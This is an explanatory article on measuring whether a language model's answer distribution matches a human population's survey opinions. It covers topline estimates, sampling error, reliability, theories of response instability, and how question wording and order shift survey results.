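# Measuring a language model's opinion distribution when survey answers are unstable

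## What it means for a model to match a population's opinions

A language model has distributional pluralism when it gives each answer to a question as often as a chosen human population does. The idea comes from research on aligning AI systems with human intentions and values, and it is one response to the fact that people's values differ. Researchers mostly test for it with opinion surveys, since surveys record how many people gave each answer. The test compares the population's distribution of answers with the model's, and both can shift with how the question is asked.

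Pollsters use the term "topline" for the share of all respondents who choose each answer to one question. For example, from 22 to 28 June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 1% gave no answer.

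If a language model were asked the question a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation, it would match the topline by answering "more concerned than excited" about 520 times, "equally concerned and excited" about 370 times and "more excited than concerned" about 90 times. A model that always answered "more concerned than excited" would give the most common American answer but would still be a poor match. The size of the mismatch depends on the measure used. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes one such measure, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the human share for each answer. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Leaving out the people who gave no answer, the model that is always concerned scores about 0.47. A model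 that picked among the three answers at random, with equal chances, would score about 0.24, which is closer to the American public even though its answers contain no information about public opinion.

### The definition and the limits its authors stated

The definition comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give any particular response as that population is. In symbols close to those of Wu and Bodhwani:

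P(y | x, model) ≈ P(y | x, group)

Here x is the question and y is an answer. The left side is the probability that the model gives y, and the right side is the share of the group that gives y. The group's shares for all the answers form the target distribution.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish distributional pluralism from two other properties. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable views, so one reply to Pew's question would describe excitement, concern and the mixture of the two. Under steerable pluralism, a model takes on a perspective the user requests, such as a school of political thought, and answers faithfully from it. Of the three, only distributional pluralism requires a count of how many people hold each view.

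One reason to want a model to match a population's opinions is representation. Sorensen and colleagues hold that AI systems should reflect the diversity of the people they serve. They object that the usual training method, which steers a model towards the responses people rate more highly, fits the model to an average preference and treats the variation around it as noise. The other reason is practical. A model that answered as a population does could stand in for that population in a social simulation, or let a researcher test a draft questionnaire before paying respondents. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) goes further, with a method for estimating a population's opinions on a question from its demographic make-up alone, without any survey answers to that question. The practical reason seems stronger, because a person who asks a chatbot one question gets one answer, chosen effectively at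 random, and the population is represented only across thousands of conversations that no single user sees.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. They note that someone must choose the population beforehand, but they don't settle whose distribution a general product such as ChatGPT should match. A model that matches a population's opinions will also reproduce the harmful ones in proportion, unless its makers first restrict it to a range of reasonable answers. For many open-ended requests, no one has data on how often people would give each response. Randomness is also unwelcome where a company needs tight control over a model's behavior, as in customer support.

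The choice of population also matters because a model can match a whole country's opinions while getting every group within it wrong. Wu and Bodhwani show this with a made-up example in which two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In the first group 80% say yes, and in the second 20% do. The model reverses the two, giving 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Across both groups combined, the people and the model each come to 50% yes, so the distance between them is zero, but within each group it is 0.6.

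### What a survey percentage is made of

Pew's 52% is an estimate for all adults living in the United States outside institutions, based on answers from 3,488 people. These respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, a standing group that Pew now recruits by writing to randomly selected addresses. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports a response rate of 86% among the 4,069 panel members sampled for this survey. The cumulative rate, which also counts people who never joined the panel or later left it, is 3%. To compensate, Pew gives some people's answers more weight than others' so that the sample resembles the population in age, education, race, religion, party, 2024 vote and other characteristics.

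Even a perfectly random sample will differ somewhat from the population because its members are selected by chance. This difference is called sampling error. Pew's margin for the full sample is plus or minus 1.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. If Pew drew many such samples, an interval of that width around each estimate would contain the population's figure about 95 times in 100. So the survey gives no good reason to prefer a model that is "more concerned" 53% of the time over one at 51%. The margins are larger for smaller groups. In a report on health chatbots drawn from the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) gives margins of 4.7 points for adults under 30 and 5.9 points for Black adults.

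These margins cover only sampling error. Pew warns that question wording and practical difficulties can add more. Survey researchers use "instrument" to mean everything about how a question is put, including its wording, the answer options and their order, the questions that came before, and whether people reply on a screen or to an interviewer. The instrument behind the 52% varied between respondents. Pew rotated the "excited" and "concerned" options, always leaving the balanced answer last, and 126 respondents answered by telephone. The topline is an average over these variants, so a researcher who shows a model the options in only one order has not quite asked it Pew's question.

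A topline also does not show whether individuals changed their answers. In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of people were more concerned than excited, 38% were equally concerned and excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The results were nearly the same a year later. Hardly anyone may have changed their mind, or many people may have changed in directions that cancelled out. Two separate samples of the public, which Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* calls a cross-sectional design, cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers need a panel, which surveys the same people again, to compare each person's two answers.

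A split-ballot experiment can isolate the effect of wording by giving random halves of one sample different versions of a question at the same time. Any gap larger than chance would produce must then come from the versions. Comparing surveys from different dates can't isolate this effect if the wording also changed. When Pew first asked the AI question, in November 2021, it began with a sentence explaining what such programs do and then referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". It found 37% more concerned and 18% more excited. Thirteen months later, with the present wording, the figures were 38% and 15%. The separate effects of wording and date are unknown, and they might have offset each other. Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’* describes a split-ballot experiment from January 2019 about local work, in which 60% of respondents said there were plenty of "jobs" available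 and 48% said there were plenty of "good jobs". That gap is easy to explain because the two versions are about different things. Gaps are harder to explain when two versions appear to ask the same thing.

Two more terms concern the quality of the answers themselves. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, follows the classical theory of testing, which splits an observed answer into a true score and a random error. Reliability is then a ratio:

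reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed answers

Reliability ranges from 0, where all differences between answers are noise, to 1, where they all reflect lasting differences between people. Alwin defines a person's true score as the average of the answers that person would tend to give, so even someone who answers by tossing a coin has a true score.

Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, estimated the ratio for 14 survey items from household panels in seven countries between 2001 and 2020. It was about 0.94 for factual items, such as household size or working hours, and about 0.77 for self-assessments, such as health or satisfaction with life. A ratio of 0.77 means that nearly a quarter of the variation in answers is random error. These items concern people's own lives, which they presumably know better than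 public policy. For the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that includes many attitude questions, Antoun and Cernat cite an earlier estimate of 0.66 to 0.68 for non-factual items. Random error matters more for a distribution than for an average, because errors that cancel in an average still spread out the individual answers. A model that exactly reproduced the observed spread would therefore reproduce the errors along with the opinions.

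Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Alwin distinguishes it from reliability, which concerns how well one is measuring something, and warns that a reliable measure need not be valid. For example, if the options were in a fixed order, a respondent who always clicked the top answer would give the same answers every year, but those answers would have nothing to do with AI. Pew looks for such patterns, and it removed two people from the June 2026 data after its quality checks.

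### Where a model's distribution comes from

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary to come next. Software then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. If the three answers to Pew's question are labeled A, B and C, and the model gives B a probability of 0.7, B will come up in about 700 of 1,000 runs. If the operator sets the software to always pick the most likely token, B will come up every time, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

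A model's "distribution" can mean several things. A researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, count its answers over repeated runs, or ask it to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating the three as interchangeable.

Sorensen and colleagues advise comparing distributions rather than averages because groups of people and probabilistic models both have distributions over answers. That is correct, but the two distributions arise differently. Pew's percentages come from thousands of people who each answered once, while the model's come from one system answering many times. The nearest human parallel to the model's distribution would be one person answering the same question repeatedly.

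The first stage of training gives some reason to expect a model to reproduce human proportions. In this stage the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and it is scored by cross-entropy, which is best when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies. If 52% of the people writing online follow a question with a certain answer, the ideal prediction for that answer is 0.52. Sorensen and colleagues argue that this makes a model's answers more like those of the people who wrote its training text, who are internet users rather than the adults of any one country. The later training that turns the model into an assistant has no such tendency, and they suspect that it makes the match worse.

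The paper's own tests supported this. They used survey questions, with American respondents as the target, and measured Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure on which 0 is a perfect match. The distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 between the raw and finished versions of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. For comparison, the distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26, so even the raw models were further from the Americans than the Japanese were. These models are now old and small, and the paper calls for larger experiments.

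### The human side of the comparison

All these comparisons start from a measured human distribution. Wu and Bodhwani call human response proportions "estimates rather than fixed truths" that depend on sample size, weighting, wording, answer order, time and setting. On that view, there is still a definite quantity to estimate, and better surveys would get closer to it.

Some survey researchers doubt that answers always reflect opinions people already held. Bond (2022), in *Ascertaining True Attitudes in Survey Research*, describes true attitudes as honestly held predispositions, and adds that some scholars question whether anyone can establish the truth about something so subjective. Some respondents have no predisposition but answer anyway, which researchers have called a non-attitude since the 1960s. Bond notes that if a question prompts people to form a judgment they didn't have before,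 the survey helps create the opinion it records. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends this criticism to alignment research, where even advocates of pluralism debate how to represent people's preferences while assuming that the responses they collect are preferences. The 52% may include both people who have worried about AI for years and people who became concerned in the few seconds between reading the question and answering it, and the topline figure counts them the same way.

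## Why people answer the same question differently when asked twice

Pew's overall results on AI have been steady, but many individuals may still have changed their answers, as panel surveys usually find. Response instability is the share of respondents who answer an identical question differently on two occasions with no relevant change in between. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) put it at about 25% for questions with two options, and note that researchers have been finding this for at least 75 years. That is halfway between perfect consistency (0%) and answering by coin toss (50%).

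Political scientists have argued about the cause since the 1960s. Philip Converse thought that many respondents had no opinion to report. Christopher Achen and others replied that people do have opinions but survey questions measure them badly. Jenke and King find both explanations inadequate and argue that people choose partly at random, even when they know which option is probably better for them.

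### People with no opinion to report

Converse's evidence, published in 1964, came from a panel of Americans whom the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlation between people's answers to the same policy question two years apart was only 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means the earlier answer doesn't help predict the later one and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the data and the dispute that followed.

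Converse gave two reasons to doubt that people had changed their minds. First, the toplines were nearly constant, so the people moving one way would have had to balance the people moving the other way almost exactly. Second, if opinions drift gradually, they should drift further in four years than in two. With a correlation of 0.4 over each two-year interval, and no connection between the drift in one interval and the drift in the next, the four-year correlation should be 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. But the four-year correlations were typically as high as the two-year ones.

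Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. Suppose 20% of a sample have a fixed view on a yes-or-no question and the other 80% toss a coin at each interview. Between the first two interviews, half of the coin tossers, or 40% of the sample, will change their answer. The 60% who repeat their answer will include the 20% with fixed views and the 40% whose coin landed the same way twice.

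Under the model, everyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 must be a coin tosser, so their 1958 answers should be useless for predicting their answers in the third interview, in 1960. If opinions had changed gradually instead, most people who had really moved from no to yes by 1958 would still say yes in 1960. Among people who gave the same answer in 1956 and 1958, the model predicts that two thirds will repeat it in 1960, namely the third with fixed views and half of the rest.

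According to Smith, the model predicted the correlations almost perfectly for one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. For the other questions, the predictions were close enough that a small amount of real change in opinion could explain the difference. On many issues, a large part of the public, up to 80% in the extreme case, seemed to have no real position.

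Converse called these people's answers non-attitudes, and supposed that they guessed to hide their ignorance or to give the interviewer what she wanted. Smith collects other evidence that people do this. In a study that Farber published in 1956, 14% to 47% of people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the question. In 1978 the General Social Survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who answered "don't know" was 4.7% when the question did not mention that option and 22.4% when it did.

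Some later evidence conflicts with the idea that a no-opinion option mainly removes people who would otherwise guess. Bond cites household experiments that Jon Krosnick and colleagues published in 2002, in which leaving out the option did not make answers less consistent over time. If the idea were right, omitting the option should have brought the guessers back and lowered consistency.

Smith also finds the idea of a non-attitude too loose. Converse's descriptions cover a person who doesn't know what the question refers to, and apparently also a person who understands it but has never thought about it and gives an honest reaction on the spot. Smith argues that there is a continuum between having an attitude and not having one, and that a model with two kinds of people obscures it.

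### Questions that measure opinions badly

Achen reanalyzed the same three interviews in 1975 and concluded that measurement error was, in words that Smith quotes, "primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents". The argument relies on the fact that random error lowers a correlation. If a question has the same reliability at both interviews, and the errors are independent, then:

observed correlation = reliability × correlation between true scores

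A question with a reliability of 0.4 can therefore show a correlation of at most 0.4, even if nobody's opinion has changed. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability gives the true one. Researchers do not know the reliability in advance, but they can estimate it from three interviews. In the simplest version of the calculation, true opinions may drift gradually, so the true correlation over four years is the product of the two true correlations over two years. Error lowers each observed correlation by the same factor. It follows that:

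reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) ÷ r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the observed correlation between the first and second interviews, and the other subscripts work the same way. If all three correlations are 0.4, the reliability is 0.4 and the true correlation is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 1. Flat correlations like these led Converse to think people had no opinions, but under this model they imply that people's opinions are perfectly stable and that the questions measure them poorly.

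This correction cannot separate noise caused by a poor question from noise caused by having no opinion. Under Alwin's definition, even someone who answers by coin toss has a true score, and it never changes. Suppose 40% of the public hold fixed views, split evenly between yes and no, and the other 60% toss coins. All three correlations will be about 0.4, and opinions will appear perfectly stable after the correction. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, avoid models of this kind partly because the models attribute noise to measurement error whatever its source.

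Researchers therefore compared how often well-informed and uninformed people changed their answers. If the questions are at fault, both groups should change their answers about equally often, but if people lack opinions, the uninformed should do so more often. Freeder and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Achen found little difference between the two groups, as did Robert Erikson in 1979. Other studies found a difference, though often not a large one.

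Converse also cited politicians as evidence, because their answers to similar questions fitted together much better than the public's. Smith considers this weak evidence for the United States, since Converse had not interviewed American politicians repeatedly and had often asked them different questions. Later studies provided some of the missing evidence. Freeder and colleagues cite two, from 1986 and 1992, in which elites' answers to identical questions were much more stable than the public's, a difference that poor question wording alone cannot easily explain.

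In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder defended the measurement-error explanation with a simpler method. They averaged each person's answers to many questions in one broad area, such as economic policy. Errors on different questions partly cancel in the average, while whatever the answers have in common remains. Freeder and colleagues reproduced the effect with an American panel that answered four economic questions in both 1972 and 1976. The questions were about taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance and aid to minorities. The correlation between the 1972 and 1976 answers averaged 0.43 for single questions and was 0.61 for all four combined.

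A stable average over many questions does not show that people hold opinions on the individual issues. Suppose that the public consists of two equal camps, whose members have a general economic leaning but no view about any particular policy. On any economic question, members of one camp give the left-wing answer with probability 0.7, and members of the other with probability 0.3. On one question, 42% of people will change their answer between interviews, and the correlation between interviews will be 0.16. An average over 25 such questions will have a correlation of about 0.83, because it mostly reflects people's general leaning.

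This makes the 2008 result less useful for distributional pluralism, because researchers usually compare a model with a population one question at a time. Answers to a single question can be very stable when people know what they think. Freeder and colleagues point out that answers to one question about party identification are as stable as scores on a 25-question policy scale, and they doubt that measurement error alone explains this.

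### Who gives the same answer four years later

Freeder and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons of informed and uninformed people had measured the wrong knowledge. They instead tested for what Converse had called knowing "what goes with what", meaning which policy positions belong to the left and which to the right. In the panel from the 1970s, they counted respondents as knowing this for an issue if the respondents placed the Democratic presidential candidate to the left of the Republican in both interviews.

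The correlation between people's scores in 1972 and 1976 was 0.88 among those who placed the candidates correctly on all four economic issues, and 0.36 among those who did so on none. General political knowledge made much less difference, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 across five levels of knowledge. Each score was an average over four questions, which should have steadied everyone's scores if poor questions had been the main problem. But the scores of people who could not place the candidates remained unstable.

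Other American and British panels showed the same pattern, and people with this knowledge gave stable answers mainly when they also agreed with their party. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves. They estimate that only about 20% to 40% of US citizens hold stable views on many policy issues.

These correlations are an imperfect measure of consistency because they depend on how far apart people's true opinions are as well as on how noisy their answers are. People who know the parties' positions may hold more extreme views, which would raise their correlation even if they were no more consistent. Freeder and colleagues acknowledge this and report similar results with other measures of stability. They take no position on whether the knowledge causes the stability. They also note that some people may answer by recalling their party's position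 each time, so a stable answer does not prove that the respondent has thought about the policy.

### Chance in the act of choosing

When a panel survey leaves a long gap between interviews, researchers cannot easily separate noise from real change. With a shorter gap, people may remember their earlier answers. Either way, some people drop out between interviews, and those who remain may be the more consistent ones. Jenke and King deal with these problems by asking a question twice in the same survey. They ran 59 online surveys, most of them built around a conjoint question, in which respondents choose between two invented options shown in a table.

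King and Jenke (2026) show an example in their conference slides: a table comparing two candidates for the US House of Representatives in 13 rows, including age, race, party, position on abortion, position on the military budget and years in office. A respondent picks a candidate, works through several similar tables about other candidates, and then sees the original pair again. Jenke and King (2026) explain in their *Supplementary Appendix* that they usually swapped the two candidates' places on the screen the second time. A small part of the instability may therefore come from people who favor one side of the screen.

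Few people seem to notice when a question is repeated. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) asked 9,472 people repeated conjoint questions for *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, and according to Jenke and King, none of them mentioned seeing the same question twice. In 53 of Jenke and King's own surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer when asked again.

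Jenke and King do not think that missing opinions can explain why people change their answers. They point out that random answers could not have produced decades of replicated findings about public attitudes, and that deliberate attempts at persuasion rarely succeed. They also argue that better wording is unlikely to help much. Adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion may push many people towards the pro-life answer, but it pushes them the same way both times, so the number who change their answer stays about the same.

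One test of whether better wording makes answers more stable used questions that the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, had improved in 2008. The old question on defense spending described a seven-point scale and asked people to place themselves on it. The new one asks whether the government should spend more, less or about the same, and then by how much. In four such comparisons, the new wording made answers slightly less stable in two and more stable, by a somewhat larger amount, in the other two. None of the differences was statistically significant.

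These experiments were too small to settle whether better wording reduces instability. Each had 106 to 120 people, according to the appendix, or about 55 per version. With groups that small, a difference in instability would have to be at least 16 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Better wording could have removed a third of the instability without the experiments detecting it.

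Jenke and King also asked the same lead-in question before the survey question both times. If people answer from whichever considerations happen to be on their minds, as John Zaller and Stanley Feldman hold, this should have made their answers more stable. The lead-in question made almost no difference. The main test of it was much larger, with 1,037 people.

Their own explanation is that there is randomness in the choice itself. Let p be the probability that a person chooses option A on any one occasion, and suppose that the two choices are independent. The person can change answers in two ways. The probability of choosing A and then B is p(1 − p), and the probability of choosing B and then A is (1 − p)p. Adding them gives the flip rate:

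probability of a changed answer = 2p(1 − p)

Someone who always chooses the same option never changes their answer. Someone who chooses option A 90% of the time will give two different answers in 18% of cases, and someone who chooses it 75% of the time will do so in 37.5% of cases. The rate is highest, at 50%, when a person is equally likely to choose either option. A sample's instability is the average of these rates across its members. If everyone leaned equally strongly towards one option or the other, an instability of 23% would mean that people chose their preferred option about 87% of the time.

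People who lean towards A do not choose it every time. Economists often assume that they would if some error did not enter their judgment just before they choose. Psychologists have documented a habit called probability matching, in which people choose an option about as often as they think it is the better one. For example, a person who is 70% sure that candidate A is better would vote for A in about seven elections out of ten. This is a poor strategy because the person would pick the better candidate in only 58% of elections (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if they voted for A every time.

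Jenke and King told survey respondents how likely each candidate was to be better. In one survey, people voted for four offices, knowing only that for each office there was a three in four chance that candidate A was "better for you and the country". Someone who wanted the best result would choose A all four times, but 45% of people did something else. In other surveys, Jenke and King made B the better candidate, or first quizzed people on the instructions and corrected their mistakes. Across eight surveys, an average of 50.5% of people chose in a way that Jenke and King classify as random.

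These results show that many people do not always take the better bet, but they are weaker evidence that people choose randomly. Someone voting for four offices may split the votes on purpose, as a hedge or to keep one side from winning everything. Deliberate splitting is less likely in two of the surveys, which asked for one vote and then repeated the question later with the candidates' odds swapped. In one of these, the better candidate's odds were nine in ten, so probability matching would make only 18% of people choose the better candidate once and the worse one once. But all eight surveys found at least 45% choosing randomly, so probability matching cannot fully explain the result. Some people may have clicked the same letter twice without noticing that the odds had changed.

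Even if people match probabilities, they change their answers only when they are unsure which option is better for them. The formula gives zero for someone who is certain, because p is 1. Someone with no idea has a p of one half and behaves exactly like one of Converse's coin tossers. Jenke and King's explanation therefore keeps non-attitudes but places them at one end of a scale, much as Smith had suggested 45 years earlier.

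### How much of the noise is intrinsic

Jenke and King call this randomness intrinsic, meaning that nobody could remove it from a living person. But some of the instability they measured is not intrinsic, since people gave steadier answers when they had more time. When Jenke and King randomly limited how long people could spend on each conjoint question, instability was about 50% with two seconds and 26% with six. Without a limit, it leveled off at around 22% once people spent about ten seconds. Instability was 21% among people who said they had not been preoccupied at all with other concerns before the survey, and 13 percentage points higher among those who said they had been very preoccupied.

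The claim therefore rests on the 20% or so that remains when people take their time. Those respondents may have changed their answers because they found the two candidates about equally good. The appendix tests this with a survey of 506 people. Instability was higher the more the two candidates had in common, but it was still about 20% when they differed on all six characteristics in the table. Jenke and King conclude from this that indifference cannot explain most of the instability. But two candidates who differ in every respect may still be hard to choose between, since a voter might prefer one candidate's party and the other's personal qualities.

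A 13-row table also gives people many chances to read it differently the second time. Jenke and King used webcams to track where 609 people looked, and found that those whose eye movements differed more between the two occasions were more likely to change their answer. To check how much of the difference came from webcam error, they played the same video of a respondent to the eye tracker twice, and the two recordings differed by 258 units. The average difference for real people was 653, so at least 60% of it came from the people rather than the equipment. This is good evidence that people vary in how they read a complicated table, but a one-sentence opinion question has much less in it to overlook.

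### From candidate profiles to opinion questions

Researchers rarely test language models with tables of invented candidates, so it matters whether the 23% also applies to ordinary survey questions. Clayton, King and colleagues find that it probably overstates the problem. Respondents in their surveys chose the same profile about 75% of the time when asked twice, and the researchers describe measurement error as "notably worse in conjoint than traditional survey questions".

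Jenke and King seem to find something different. In a survey of 3,521 people, they measured the instability of ten ordinary questions and a conjoint question. The question about gender had almost no instability, and the conjoint question was near the middle, at 26%. The most unstable question, at 53%, asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from much tougher environmental regulation of business to less of it.

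Part of the disagreement probably comes from how changed answers are counted. On a seven-point scale, a move from 4 to 5 counts the same as a move from 1 to 7. People choosing at random would change their answer 86% of the time with seven options and 50% of the time with two. So the 53% rate of change on the environmental question does not mean that people were guessing, and it is not comparable with the 23% rate on a choice between two candidates. For a simple question with two options, the lower instability implied by Clayton and colleagues' comparison seems the better guide.

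Jenke and King also argue that instability has not changed since 1948, when voters in Elmira, New York, reported their voting intentions twice, a month apart. That question was much simpler than a conjoint table. But after accounting for people who left the panel, they estimate instability in Elmira at from 11% to 33%, and some voters may really have changed their minds during the election year.

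Some of their findings do apply to ordinary questions. In a survey of 237 people, reported in the appendix, preoccupied respondents were also less consistent on four standard questions about when abortion should be legal. The range from near zero for gender to 53% for the environmental scale also suggests that the questions matter more than the small rewording experiments would lead one to expect. Jenke and King accept this in practice, since they advise researchers to reduce instability by writing simpler questions. They attribute the effect to the mental effort that difficult questions require, while a defender of the measurement-error explanation would say that those questions measure opinion poorly.

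### What the explanations imply for a topline

An instability of 23% on a yes-or-no question could come from two very different publics. In one, everybody leans towards an answer and gives it 87% of the time. In the other, 54% of people never change their answer and 46% choose yes or no with equal probability each time. A third interview would not distinguish them, because in both about 65% of people would give the same answer three times. This is why Converse's success in predicting the 1960 answers could rule out gradual change but could not prove that the public contained people with no opinions.

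A fourth interview would help distinguish the two publics. About 8% of people would give each answer twice in the public where everyone leans, compared with about 17% in the public with coin tossers. Freeder and colleagues cite analyses of four-wave panels, published by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi in 2001, that fit Converse's view better than the measurement-error view.

The same survey result can mean different things depending on why people change their answers. Clayton and colleagues model each answer as a true preference that the respondent sometimes misreports. In a yes-or-no question, these errors pull the result towards 50%, because the larger side has more people who can misreport. If 80% of people prefer yes and everyone reports their preference correctly 87% of the time, about 72% will answer yes, and about 23% will change their answer when asked again. The survey would show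 the same figures if nearly half of the population had no opinion and were equally likely to answer yes or no, while about 91% of the rest favored yes. A language model that answers yes 72% of the time would match the survey equally well in both cases.

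## How wording, order and answer options change survey results

Random changes in people's answers largely cancel out in the overall result, but a change in the question shifts many people's answers in the same direction, which changes the result. Surveying more people doesn't remove this effect and only lets researchers measure it more precisely.

Survey researchers study these effects with split-ballot experiments, in which some gap between the two halves of the sample will arise by chance. If N people divide evenly between two versions of a question, the chance gap will be smaller than this in about 95% of experiments:

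196 ÷ √N percentage points

With 1,000 people, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points, or somewhat less if opinion is lopsided. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports 27 experiments from telephone surveys of American adults between 1974 and 1984. The table gives an example of each main type, with the chance gap for its sample size.

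| Change to the question | Subject and date | Gap (points) | Chance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | Speeches against democracy, December 1983 | 18.6 | 9 |
| A related question comes first | Japanese limits on American goods, March 1983 | 26.9 | 10 |
| Agree or disagree, instead of a choice between two views | Blame for crime, February 1975 | 15.2 | 7 |
| An added counterargument | Compulsory union membership, fall 1974 | 9.2 | 5 |
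| An added middle option | Penalties for marijuana, February 1976 | 13.3 | 6 |
| Options in a different order | Future oil supply, late 1982 | 12.9 | 7 |

A gap between the results of two versions of a question counts as measurement error only if it comes from a change in form, not meaning. When only the form changes, people with settled opinions should give equivalent answers to both versions. Pew's questions about "jobs" and "good jobs" differed in meaning, so both results may have been right.

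*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a telephone experiment in which interviewers asked whether family income was more than each of a series of amounts. When they started at $5,000 and worked up, 37.5% of people reported $15,000 or more. When they started at $25,000 and worked down, 63.7% did. At least one of those figures must be badly wrong, because income has a true value. Opinions have no outside record to check against, so a split-ballot experiment can show that two versions of a question produce different results but usually can't show which version is better.

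### Questions with opposite wordings

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment that researchers have repeated ever since. Rugg asked one half of the sample whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and asked the second half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% of the first half would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them. If the two halves were alike, at least 21% of people would have said no to both questions.

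Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser confirmed the effect in experiments they published as a book in 1981. In Krosnick and Schuman's experiment of December 1983, about 37% would not allow the speeches and 19% would forbid them. Far fewer people opposed the speeches than in Rugg's time, but the gap between the two wordings was nearly the same size. In an April 1984 repeat with a five-point answer scale, the gap was 10.7 points.

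The effect is less dependable in other surveys. Bregje Holleman combined the results of many such experiments in 1999 and found a large average effect, but it varied so much that some experiments would probably show the reverse (summarized in Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013, *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*).

It is still arguable whether "forbid" changes a question's meaning or only its form. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) argues that people have similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into a yes or a no. On this account only the form changes, and Holleman considers the two questions equally valid. But Krosnick and Schuman cite an earlier argument that "not allowing" sounds milder than "forbidding". Someone who wants the government neither to approve of nor to ban such speeches could sincerely answer no to both questions.

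For a yes-or-no question, a 21-point gap is a total variation distance of 0.21. A model that perfectly matched the answers to one of Rugg's questions would therefore be 0.21 away from the answers to the other, almost as far as random guessing was from Pew's result on AI (0.24).

With other pairs of opposites, the choice of word often has little effect on answers. Kamoen and colleagues ran 12 experiments, each with about 200 Dutch speakers, who read a text and rated it on 13 qualities. For five of the 13 pairs of adjectives, people were more willing to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one. For example, they rated a text as more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was, by 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. The other eight pairs showed no general effect.

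Agree-or-disagree questions have a different problem because some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. Schuman and Presser tested this with the statement "Individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness". Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed. When a separate group heard the statement with "individuals" and "social conditions" swapped, 43.2% disagreed, which leaves 56.8% who agreed. The two shares add up to 116.4%, so apparently at least 16% of people would have agreed with both statements. Agreeing with both is contradictory, although someone who blames both causes equally could consistently disagree with both. Agreement bias is therefore a clearer case of error than the effect of switching between "forbid" and "allow".

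Asking people whether they "favor or oppose" a policy, instead of whether they "favor" it, barely changes their answers. Adding a counterargument has more effect. Krosnick and Schuman's surveys asked about a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun, and some versions added that it might interfere too much with citizens' rights. Support fell by 1 to 8 points in the five gun control experiments and by 6 to 12 points in the four on compulsory union membership. A counterargument may raise an issue that people had not considered, so much of this drop could reflect a change in the question's meaning.

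### Questions that come earlier

Question order had one of its largest known effects in a 1948 experiment. When Americans were asked whether the United States should admit Communist news reporters, 37% said yes. The figure was 73% among those who had first been asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) recounts the experiment and notes that Schuman and Presser found a considerably smaller effect in 1980. The usual explanation is that people who have just claimed a right for their own side feel obliged to grant it to the other.

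Stark and colleagues tested a similar pair of questions in a large replication. Between 2013 and 2015 they ran two question-order experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries. One experiment asked whether labor unions, and whether businesses, "should be permitted to spend their money to help elect or defeat candidates". In 1947, 23% of Americans had said yes for unions when that question came first, and 16% when it followed the question about businesses. In 2014 the figures were 43% and 38%, so question order still affected answers nearly 70 years later, even though the share saying yes had roughly doubled.

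If fairness explains the order effect, it should appear only where people would otherwise treat unions and businesses differently. The results roughly fit. Order mattered in the United States and in five of the six other countries where people favored one over the other. It made no significant difference in Germany, Norway or Sweden, where the two had about equal support to begin with.

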